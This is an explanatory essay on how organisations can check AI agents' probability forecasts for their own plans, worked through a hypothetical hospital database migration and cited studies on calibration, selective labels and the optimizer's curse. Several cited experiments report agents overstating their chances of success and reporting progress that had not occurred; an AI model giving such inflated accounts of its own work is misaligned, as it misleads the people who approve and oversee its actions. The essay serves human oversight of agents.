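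Suppose that in a simplified epidemic, policymakers order social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. A forecast of 90% triggers distancing, which makes the true probability zero, while a forecast of 10% triggers nothing, so the true probability is 100%. No other number is correct either, however much the forecaster knows. But the forecaster can say that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both forecasts stay correct whatever the policymakers do.

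Boeken and colleagues prove when this solution works in general. Suppose we have a causal diagram, which shows what can influence what but not how, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the conditions it names. If it can also affect the outcome in another way, a correct forecast may still exist, but the diagram alone can't guarantee it.

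The hospital's forecast could easily affect the outcome by another route. If staff read that the overnight copy is very likely to succeed, they may not test the backup, which makes a permanent loss more likely even though the plan is the same. The agent can fix this by forecasting what will happen if the manager approves the plan and staff have tested a backup. Finding every such route may be hard, and Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be difficult to justify in practice. The theorem also concerns only whether a correct forecast exists. A forecaster may gain by reporting a different one, and the hospital will never observe the outcomes of the options it turns down.

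### Accurate forecasts that cause harm

A self-fulfilling forecast can do harm while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre that has treated everyone decides, because of the side effects, to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and it correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse outlook. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

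Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months when everyone receives radiotherapy. If doctors then stop treating the fast-growing group, its survival drops to 20%. The gap between the groups doubles from 20 to 40 points, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Auditors who measured only discrimination would count this as a success. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such cases can arise without extreme treatment effects.

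A forecast laid out like the hospital's table would have shown the problem in advance. For patients with fast-growing tumours, it would have given 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. For the others, it might have given 60% and 58%.

A calibration check would have revealed the change, since the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But an auditor can't treat calibration as a simple test of safety either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting in which doctors previously treated every patient alike. They prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, then either treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. Useful and harmful models in this setting must therefore both lose calibration.

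*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both cases. In one example, a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, doctors give fluids and steroids in time, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. In the other, a hospital offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for one group of transplant patients, so they don't get the machine and they die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 0% for that group.

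The data manager's record could mislead in the same ways. If the agent forecasts a 30% chance of lost bookings and the manager responds by ordering a second backup, the 30% will look too high when no bookings are lost. The record should therefore include what people did in response to each forecast, as well as what happened.

### What the forecast leaves out

Even a forecast that meets every requirement covers only the consequences it lists. Suppose the hospital's old database also sends the patient transport service a list of the next day's pick-ups, and nobody has written this down. The overnight copy preserves every booking and the clinics open on time, but the new server never sends the list, so patients who can't travel alone miss their appointments. Because the bookings are intact, the records officer finds no database fault and marks the forecast as correct.

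The reviewer could also ask for the probability of a harm that isn't on the list and is serious enough for an incident report. Over many plans, the hospital could compare these probabilities with the actual incidents and learn how often the agent's lists are incomplete, but the data manager would still not know what is missing from tonight's list.

Sometimes the agent could have named the problem but didn't. When Zhang and Coston told models to train only on cases without an intervention, even the newest models named an assumption behind that method in only 21% of the responses that used it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models statistics that could not establish cause and effect, such as faster report-writing at a company that had adopted AI while also changing its procedures. The models named a specific reason for doubt in 92% to 100% of answers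 when asked for an academic analysis, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for management advice based on the same data.

A one-line request to reconsider the judgement in terms of cause and effect raised the rate for management advice to between 73% and 100%. The study used only six scenarios, and the AI judge was one of the models under test. The request also contained a hint of the kind of doubt Okumura was looking for. Even so, it takes little effort to put the same request to an agent that has just recommended its own plan.

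A question like that can bring out a doubt the agent could have raised, but it won't help if the agent has no information about the transport list. The drivers who use the list every morning are the most likely to know about it, and nothing in the forecast would prompt the data manager to ask them.

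## Measuring whether the forecasts are calibrated

One outcome can't show whether a forecast was good, because a plan with a 92% chance of going well still fails about one time in twelve. The hospital needs a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. Suppose its agents now propose changes to all its computer systems, and the data manager has approved 200 changes in a year.

### Keeping and scoring the log

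The forecast should go into a log before the data manager decides on the plan, and neither the manager nor the agent should be able to edit the entry. Each entry should include the plan, the probability, the date when the records officer will judge the outcome, the version of the AI model and the manager's decision. The log should include refused plans too. Each new version of the model needs its own record, because its errors may differ from the previous version's.

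The hospital also needs a rule for missing probabilities. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) counts a missing or unreadable probability as 50% in its experiments. Leaving such plans out would make an agent's forecasts look better than they are if the agent tends to omit the probability when a plan looks doubtful.

The next step is to sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability and compare each group's probability with how often the predicted events happened. In these invented results, the agent used only four probabilities, which keeps the arithmetic short.

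| Stated chance of success | Plans | Succeeded | Share that succeeded | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 12 |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 20 |
| 87.8% on average | 200 | 145 | 72.5% | 15.3 |

The agent is overconfident at every level. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of plans in each group. Here it is 15.3 points.

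In small groups of plans, the success rate can differ from the forecast by chance. With 8 successes in 20 plans, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, so the 60% row alone doesn't prove overconfidence. The 97% row is much stronger evidence, because with 68 successes in 80 plans, the true rate plausibly lies between about 76% and 91%. If a perfectly calibrated agent gave 20 plans an 80% chance of success, the observed rate would still differ from 80% by about 7 points on average. An auditor can simulate a calibrated agent on the same log to see how much error chance alone would produce.

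The Brier score for this log is 0.204. That number means little alone, because it depends heavily on how often plans succeed. A forecaster that gave every plan the overall success rate of 72.5% would score 0.725 × 0.275, or 0.199, which is slightly better than the agent. Yet the agent clearly knew something about which plans were risky. Splitting the score into three parts explains this:

Brier score = 0.199 − 0.020 + 0.025 = 0.204

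The 0.199 is the score of the constant forecast. Sorting the plans into groups with different success rates improved the agent's score by 0.020, but overconfidence worsened it by 0.025, the average squared gap between the stated and actual rates.

### Testing discrimination and recalibrating

Matsnev's test of confidence scores also measures discrimination in a log of forecasts. The result, called AUROC, is how often a success scores higher than a failure, and *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts a tie as half. The hospital's log contains 145 successful plans and 55 failed ones, which make 7,975 pairs. The agent scores 68% on these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

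A score for the whole log can hide an agent's inability to tell good plans from bad ones of the same kind. Suppose another agent handles 100 routine updates, of which 95 succeed, and 100 migrations, of which 60 succeed. If it gives every update a 95% chance of success and every migration a 60% chance, its AUROC is 75%, although it can't tell a good migration from a bad one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that pooled scores mix foresight with task difficulty in this way. The hospital should therefore also measure discrimination within each kind of plan, where this agent would score 50%.

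Recalibration replaces each stated probability with one that fits the record. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. One version works on the logarithm of the odds, where *p* is the stated probability and *q* the corrected one:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For the hospital's log, *a* = −0.6 and *b* = 0.7 fit well. With these values, a stated 97% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 72%, 80% becomes 59% and 60% becomes 42%. If the hospital required a 95% chance of success, 80 of these plans would meet the requirement on the stated figures, but none would after correction.

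The hospital must test the correction on plans that it didn't use to fit the curve. The curve will partly fit chance patterns in the log, so testing it on the same plans would make it look more accurate than it is. The hospital could fit the curve on the first 120 plans and test it on the last 80, which would also show whether a correction fitted to older plans works on newer ones. The correction can stop working if the mix of plans changes or the agent starts adjusting its forecasts in response to the correction.

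Recalibration with a rising curve keeps the plans in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 68%. Recalibration can recover at most the 0.025 that the agent lost through overconfidence. To sort the plans better, the agent needs better information or must use the information it has better.

### How well AI systems forecast world events

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system in the 2026 results.

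ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, shows similar results. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

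These results are little help in judging the 97% forecast that came with the overnight copy, because some of the skill on ForecastBench comes from market prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price that ForecastBench had shown them, and none demonstrably beat it. There is no market on whether a hospital's bookings will be intact the next morning, so the agent has no such price to copy.

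The winning systems also work differently from an agent that estimates the probability that its own plan will succeed. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. Most of the information it needs is public, unlike the condition of the hospital's database.

To approve a plan, people also need a forecast that is conditional on carrying it out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander interviewed thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters, and new measurements were some months away.

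Forecasters aren't skilled at every public question either. The best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Agents that forecast their own work instead overestimate how well they will do.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

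Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. The researchers collected estimates before the work, based on the task alone, and after the work, based on the finished code. In another variation, they told the estimating agent to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating.

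| Model | Tasks that succeeded | Average forecast before the work | Average forecast after the work | Average after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All nine averages are far too high. The Brier scores are also worse than those of a constant forecast. A forecaster that gave every GPT task a 35% chance would have scored 0.23, while GPT's best method scored 0.31. For Gemini the figures are 0.17 and 0.51, and for Claude 0.20 and 0.26. A reviewer who knew only how often each agent usually succeeds would have forecast better than the agent did.

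The agents were also poor at distinguishing successes from failures, and they tended to do worse after seeing the finished work. The AUROC fell from 62% to 58% for GPT, from 64% to 55% for Claude, and from 53% to 51% for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, none of these drops is statistically significant, though all three models show one. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. On one task involving a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading tidy code that seemed to handle the setting, but the code failed.

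The hospital's agent forecasts between these two points, after writing a plan but before carrying it out. A well-written plan might distract it in the same way. Before any plan exists, the hospital could ask a separate copy of the model for an estimate based on the job description and the database, then use the lower of that estimate and the agent's forecast. In the software experiment, using the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, instead of the later estimate alone, reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude.

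Asking for bugs worked better, with calibration errors of 0.30 and 0.24, but more than doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount on successful tasks (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points), so they were lower overall but no better at distinguishing failures from successes. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and its AUROC rose from 55% to 64%. That gain may be real, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

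For GPT, Platt scaling cut the calibration error to 0.01, a much larger improvement than asking the model for bugs produced. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they tested the fitted curve on separate tasks, so the true error may be higher. The AUROC stayed at 58%. With discrimination that weak, calibrated forecasts would put most tasks fairly close to 35%, and a reviewer would learn little about which to refuse.

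Forecasts made during the work were no more helpful. Confidence fell on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Someone who stopped a run whenever the agent lost confidence would have stopped many runs that succeeded.

These models are about a year old. Later agents succeed at more software tasks, and that alone can shrink the gap without improving discrimination. An auditor who sees better calibration in a newer model should check whether its discrimination has also improved.

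Agents were also overconfident in experiments outside software repair. Matsnev tested agents on household, shopping and website tasks, and their stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three prompting methods. Matsnev suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it, and recommends using stated confidence only to rank runs unless someone has recalibrated it.

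*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models as agents in simulated rooms, on tasks such as putting a key on a table. Before, during and after each task, the agent reported which requirements it had met or would meet, and how confident it was. The researchers sometimes made an action fail without an error message, or undid something the agent had already achieved, and the agent had to notice this from what it could see.

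Agents forecast the final outcome more accurately as the work went on, but they overestimated their current progress by more in the later stages. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when earlier work was undone, and these mistakes raised their expectations of success. Their confidence figures still distinguished correct judgements from wrong ones to some degree. The overestimates are a reason for the hospital to have someone other than the agent check progress during a long migration, particularly near the end.

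An organisation can also forecast an agent's success without asking the agent. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates each agent's ability and each task's difficulty from past results and task features, then combines them into a probability of success. The method makes useful predictions for new software tasks, but some of its inputs come from a known correct solution, which nobody has before approving a new plan. The hospital would have to use what it knows in advance, such as the size of the database and the agent's record on similar ones.

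### Forecasts of what an action would change

A success forecast covers whether the plan will work, but the reviewer also needs to know how the plan will affect everything else. Forecasts of those effects are hard to check in the real world, where we can observe only one version of events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations compete over hundreds of turns. The researchers gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. Because they could save the game, they could also change one thing and play on to see its effect.

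Forecasts were less accurate for events further ahead. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the models did worse than that at 150 and 210 turns. On questions that asked for a quantity, such as the number of cities, the error grew almost fivefold between 30 and 210 turns. The models answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly, so they hadn't misread the reports.

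Bad outcomes were much more common than the forecasts implied. For quantities, each model gave a 10th percentile, a value that the result should fall below only one time in ten. At 180 to 210 turns, about half of civilisations' treasury balances fell below that value. This figure applies only to treasuries, which wars and other shocks can empty, but the hospital's worst outcomes also come from disruption. If the agent gives an 80% range of one to six hours of downtime, the chance of more than six hours may be well above the 10% that the range implies.

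To test forecasts under intervention, Lee and colleagues either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine models and both changes, forecasts that took the change into account were on average closer to the result than the model's original forecasts, though the gains were small (0.013 to 0.062).

A model might change its forecast just because the question contains an "if". Lee and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 by adding a placebo condition that changed nothing. The Brier score stayed about the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169 for ordinary questions. When the condition was a real change of government, the score rose to 0.360, again worse than answering 50% every time. The model was therefore much worse at forecasting the changed game, and the wording of the question wasn't the cause.

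The intervention tests are small pilots of 2025 models in a simplified world with computer-controlled opponents, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for hospital databases. They do show that a model can score well on ordinary forecasts and poorly on forecasts of an action's consequences. An auditor should therefore score the two separately.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, tested a newer model and compared models with people. They used five real changes to the rules for fact-checking notes on Weibo, a Chinese social network, such as paying people for approved notes. For each change, forecasters predicted whether each of four measures of activity would rise more than 20% above a projection from earlier data, fall more than 20% below it, or stay within that range. They made separate predictions for the first two weeks and for days 29 to 90, which made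 40 questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 66.7% correctly, three other models 39% to 53%, and 12 people an average of 50%.

A forecast could get the direction of an effect right without predicting how activity would vary from day to day. Fan and colleagues also used the models to set up simulations of daily activity after each change, but the simulated activity barely tracked the real activity, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. A manager could use a correct "more notes" forecast to decide in favour of the change, but not to plan staffing for a given day.

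The direction test covers only five rule changes, which means many of the 40 answers depend on the same events. Other developments at the time may have caused some of the shifts. The forecasters gave directions without probabilities, so the test doesn't measure their calibration.

### Refused plans have no outcomes

The hospital can score a forecast only if it carries out the plan. When the data manager refuses a plan, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court can observe whether a released defendant returns, but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned if released. The judge may also have noticed something that isn't in the file, so released and jailed defendants may differ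 even when their files are identical.

Suppose the hospital's agent gives each of 100 plans an 80% chance of success. Unlike the agent, the data manager knows that a contractor recently altered some of the tables, and refuses the 40 plans that involve them.

| Decision | Plans | Would succeed if carried out | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 54 (90%) | Yes |
| Refused | 40 | 16 (40%) | No |
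| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | Only in part |

The record shows 90% success against a forecast of 80%, so the agent looks too cautious. An auditor who recalibrated on this record would raise the forecast to 90%. But without the manager's knowledge of the contractor, the true rate is 70%, so the auditor should lower the forecast instead.

Refusing plans because of their forecasts leaves a different gap in the record. If the manager refuses every plan with a forecast below 95%, there are no outcomes for those plans, and nobody can check whether a plan at 70% is riskier than one at 97%.

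Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution, called contraction, for organisations with several decision-makers who differ in strictness. Suppose a rota gives two reviewers 100 plans each, with a similar mix. The lenient reviewer approves 90 and the strict one approves 70, and 12 of the strict reviewer's 70 fail. The auditor takes the lenient reviewer's 90 approved plans, all of which have outcomes, and removes the 20 with the lowest forecast chances of success, leaving 70 to compare with the strict reviewer's 70. If only 7 of them failed, using the forecasts to choose which extra plans to refuse worked better than the strict reviewer's judgment. The comparison is invalid if the strict reviewer gets harder plans, and it gives no information about the 10 plans that even the lenient reviewer refused.

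Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in strictness between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that releasing people according to a statistical model's predictions could reduce missed court appearances by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances. Accounting for the missing outcomes therefore doesn't always favour the human decision-maker.

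An organisation that approves computer changes can also test its refusals by carrying out a few refused plans chosen at random, which a bail court can't easily do. The hospital would limit this to low-stakes plans that it can reverse. Suppose all 40 refused plans qualify and it carries out 10, of which 4 succeed. Each of the 10 represents four refused plans, so the estimate for all 100 plans is 54 + 16 successes, or 70%. With only ten plans tested, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 81%, so the hospital would need to test more before changing the agent's forecasts. It also can't assume that the result applies to high-stakes refused plans.

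For those, it can run the plan in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where mistakes do no damage, but one run isn't enough. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran agents on four scientific tasks under hundreds of set-ups, five times each. In 42% of the set-ups, some runs finished and others didn't, and the researchers concluded that a reliable comparison takes about five runs. The information given to the agent affected results more than the time limit or model size did, so a sandbox agent that receives better instructions than the real one would make the plan look safer than it is.

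A sandbox also lets the hospital test forecasts on cases where it knows the answer. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, did this with an agent that answers yes-or-no questions about data. They shuffled each column of a dataset separately to destroy any relationship between the columns, then ran the agent 100 times on the shuffled data and 100 times on the real data. For one of the eleven datasets, the agent leaned towards "yes" on the real data, but its answers overlapped too much with those on the shuffled data to support that conclusion. The agent's stated confidence also poorly predicted whether its conclusion would stay the same from run to run. The hospital could similarly give its agent a database with damage that is certain to ruin the overnight copy. If the forecast stays at 97%, it doesn't depend on the state of the database.

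The copy won't include everything that matters. A sandbox without the patient transport service would miss the lost pick-up list, however many times the hospital ran it. A simulation can add staff, patients and connected services, and can replay the same night with and without the plan. It can also run the same plan hundreds of times, so that the auditor can compare a 97% forecast with a frequency rather than a single result. Lee and colleagues propose this for their game. The simulated outcomes depend on the designers' assumptions, so the hospital has to compare some of those outcomes with real migrations.

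### Harms too rare to check

Suppose the hospital has carried out 300 plans and none has caused serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 1% per plan, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the record can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* plans without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

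| True rate of harm per plan | Chance of no harm in 300 plans | Harm-free plans needed to exclude this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

At 200 plans a year, the hospital would need about 15 years without a serious harm to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. It would have replaced the AI model many times by then. The calculation also assumes that the plans are independent and equally risky. If 280 of the 300 plans were routine updates, the record provides very little evidence about migrations.

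The Brier score barely changes when an agent understates the probability of a rare outcome. If the true rate is 1% and the agent forecasts 0.1%, it has understated the danger tenfold, but its expected score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 per plan. In a log of 200 plans, ordinary variation in the common outcomes would completely hide that difference.

The hospital can learn sooner from more frequent events that tend to come before 100 patients lose an appointment, such as a failed backup or damaged bookings that staff find in time to repair. If the agent says that backups fail in 1% of migrations and they fail in 5 of the first 50, its forecasts of worse events deserve little trust. The hospital still needs another source, such as other hospitals' records, to estimate how often a failed backup leads to lost appointments.

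Stated ranges offer another quick check. Suppose the agent gives a number of hours that downtime should exceed only one time in ten. Over 20 migrations, about two should exceed it. A calibrated agent would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing ten exceed it. The treasuries in Freeciv fell below their stated limit that often, half the time. Passing this test shows that an agent's one-in-ten figures are about right, but its one-in-a-thousand figures could still be wrong by a large factor.

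## Correcting for plans chosen because their forecasts were good

Picking the plan with the best forecast can inflate that forecast, even if the agent forecasts every candidate without bias. Suppose the hospital's agent has ten ways to migrate the database, and each would succeed 80% of the time. It rehearses each plan ten times on a copy of the database and proposes the one with the most successes. On average, the winner succeeds in 9.7 of its ten rehearsals, so the data manager sees a forecast of about 97%. The agent reported its results accurately, but the winning plan was just the luckiest in rehearsal, and its chance of success in the real migration is still 80%.

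The option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option with that estimate is worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

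Expected disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, but not by as much as the 2006 paper indicated. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported an error in the simulation behind one of their figures. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21, not 0.05. The original value of 0.85 for equal options was correct.

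### Why choosing creates the error

A short argument shows that this happens with any number of plans. The winner is the plan with the highest estimate, even if another plan is actually better.

1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's estimate.
2. The best plan's estimate equals its true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased.
3. The best plan's true value is at least as high as the winner's.

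On average, then, the chosen plan's estimated value is at least as high as its true value. The two averages are equal only if the chosen plan is always the best one.

A choice may be sound even when the estimate for the chosen option is too optimistic, as Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes this overestimate from *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best option. Suppose the chosen plan has a forecast of 97% but a true chance of success of 85%, while the best plan's true chance is 90%. The forecast is 12 points too high, and the regret is 5 points. Correcting the forecast after the choice can remove the 12-point error, but removing the regret requires choosing a different plan.

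### Shrinking the forecast

The usual correction moves the winner's estimate towards the average for plans of its kind. Suppose that the true values of such plans vary around an average *m* with standard deviation *t*, and that the forecast errors have standard deviation *e*. If both follow a normal distribution and the errors are independent, the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between plans is:

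*h* = *t*² / (*t*² + *e*²)

The best guess at a plan's true value is then *m* + *h* × (estimate − *m*). If plans differ a lot and forecasts are precise, *h* is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. If plans are nearly identical and forecasts are noisy, *h* is close to 0, and a high estimate is mostly due to luck.

The same quantities give the size of the overestimate. Let κ be the average highest value among *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three draws and 1.54 for ten. The winner's estimate is on average κ√(*t*² + *e*²) above *m*. A share *h* of that is real, and the rest is error:

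average overestimate = (1 − *h*) × κ × √(*t*² + *e*²)

With ten plans and *t* = *e* = 1, the winner's estimate averages 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.18, above the average plan. Since *h* is 0.5, the winner is actually 1.09 better than average, so its estimate is 1.09 too high. Multiplying 2.18 by 0.5 removes the excess.

| Plans compared | Winner's estimate above average | Winner's true value above average | Overestimate |
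|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Comparing more plans therefore yields a better plan but a more inflated forecast. Multiplying the forecast by 0.5 corrects it in every row, whereas subtracting a fixed 1.09 would be right only when ten plans are compared.

Suppose the hospital's migration plans succeed 80% of the time on average, and both standard deviations are 5 percentage points. Out of ten plans, the one with the highest forecast will typically have a forecast of about 91% and a true chance of about 85%. If the hospital requires 90%, that plan will be approved on its original forecast but rejected once the forecast is corrected.

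To apply this correction, the hospital must know how well such plans do on average, how much their true values vary and how large the forecast errors are. A wrong assumption can leave part of the bias in place. If the hospital assumes the true values vary by 1 when they vary by only 0.5, it will multiply by 0.5 instead of 0.2 and still overrate the plan with the highest forecast out of ten by about 0.52.

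The correction may also change which plan looks best when the size of the error differs between plans. Suppose *t* = 1 and an agent is choosing between a familiar plan and a new one. The familiar plan has an estimate of 1.5 above average with an error of 0.5, so *h* is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 1.2. The new plan has an estimate of 2 above average with an error of 1.5, so *h* is 0.31 and the corrected estimate is about 0.6. The agent would propose the new plan based on the original estimates, but the familiar plan is the better choice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method for online experiments that similarly lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

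Removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. Berman and colleagues point out that this matters when the alternative is to keep an existing system, as in the hospital's choice between migrating and keeping the old server. The corrected estimate may be too uncertain to show whether the change is an improvement. In their simulations, no method was best for every purpose. Uncorrected estimates did best when the options differed greatly. When the options were similar, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose an option and another to estimate its value.

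### When the same model chooses and evaluates

An agent uses *model-based evaluation* when it predicts the results of several plans, picks the best and reports that plan's predicted result. The same prediction is used to choose the plan and as evidence that the plan is good. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found that this is normal practice in research too. It examined 55 *Management Science* papers that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement relied on a model's predictions of what would have happened under the new decisions. Of those, 35 used exactly the same model to choose and evaluate the decisions.

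The papers often defended this by saying that the model was accurate or well calibrated. Others evaluated it on separate data. Bastani and colleagues prove that a large bias can remain even when all of these conditions hold and the data are randomised.

One of their examples is easy to adapt to the hospital. Suppose the agent can set the copying speed from zero to the maximum. The number of records copied overnight rises steadily to 100,000 at 99% of maximum speed. Above that the server starts to fail, and at full speed it copies nothing. Engineers have tested randomly chosen speeds, and the agent fits a straight line to the results. For 99% of speeds, the line is within 1,500 records of the actual number. But the line keeps rising all the way to full speed, so the agent chooses that speed and forecasts 99,500 records when the actual number will be zero.

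Average accuracy looks good here because the large errors affect only 1% of speeds, but the agent's search leads to that 1%. Randomising the speeds doesn't help, because a straight line is the wrong shape however the engineers collect the data. Splitting the data doesn't help either, because a second line fitted to separate data would be almost the same.

A more flexible model could learn the right shape, but it would need *regularisation*, a penalty that pulls estimated effects towards zero when little data supports them. In another example from Bastani and colleagues, nearly all past refugees went to city B and very few to city A. Suppose a refugee would score 10 points below average on employment in either city. The regularised model correctly predicts 10 below in B, but predicts only 5 below in A, where it has little data. It therefore recommends A for a 5-point gain that doesn't exist.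 A second model trained on separate data would make the same mistake.

### The refugee-matching simulation

Bastani and colleagues then tested a real use of this method. US resettlement agencies assign refugees to locations around the country, and researchers have proposed choosing those locations based on predicted employment. Published evaluations estimated that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

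The simulation used the refugee characteristics and the 43 locations from one of those studies, but was set up so that reassigning refugees could not raise the expected number who found work. Each refugee's chance of a job was the average of a personal score and a location score, so no one was especially suited to any location. Every location was also filled to capacity, so a new assignment could only change who got the good locations.

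The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The original study's method, which used boosted decision trees, produced estimated gains of around 60%. Two other kinds of model produced moderate estimated gains, though Bastani and colleagues warn that the ranking changed in other versions of the simulation. Evaluating the assignments with models retrained on resampled data did not reliably remove the bias.

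*Inverse probability weighting* (IPW) avoids the problem because it doesn't use predicted outcomes. It needs past decisions that involved chance, with known probabilities. The evaluator finds the past cases in which the actual decision happened to match what the new policy would have chosen. Each matching case counts in inverse proportion to its probability:

estimated result = (1/*N*) × the sum, over matching cases, of outcome ÷ probability of that decision

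For example, suppose a hospital chose between two migration methods by coin toss for 200 low-risk databases. A new rule for choosing the method would pick the same method as the coin toss for about 100 of them. Counting each of those outcomes twice gives an estimate of how the rule would have performed on all 200. The estimate is unbiased if every option had some chance of being chosen and nobody used these outcomes to design the rule.

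The drawback of IPW is its high variance. With 43 equally likely locations, a new assignment of 1,000 refugees would send only about 23 people to the same place as the old one. If about a third of them found work, the 95% margin of error for their employment rate would be roughly 19 percentage points either way. Bastani and colleagues call the worst situation "medium data", where there is enough data to build a model that looks accurate but too little for an IPW estimate to be convincing evidence against it.

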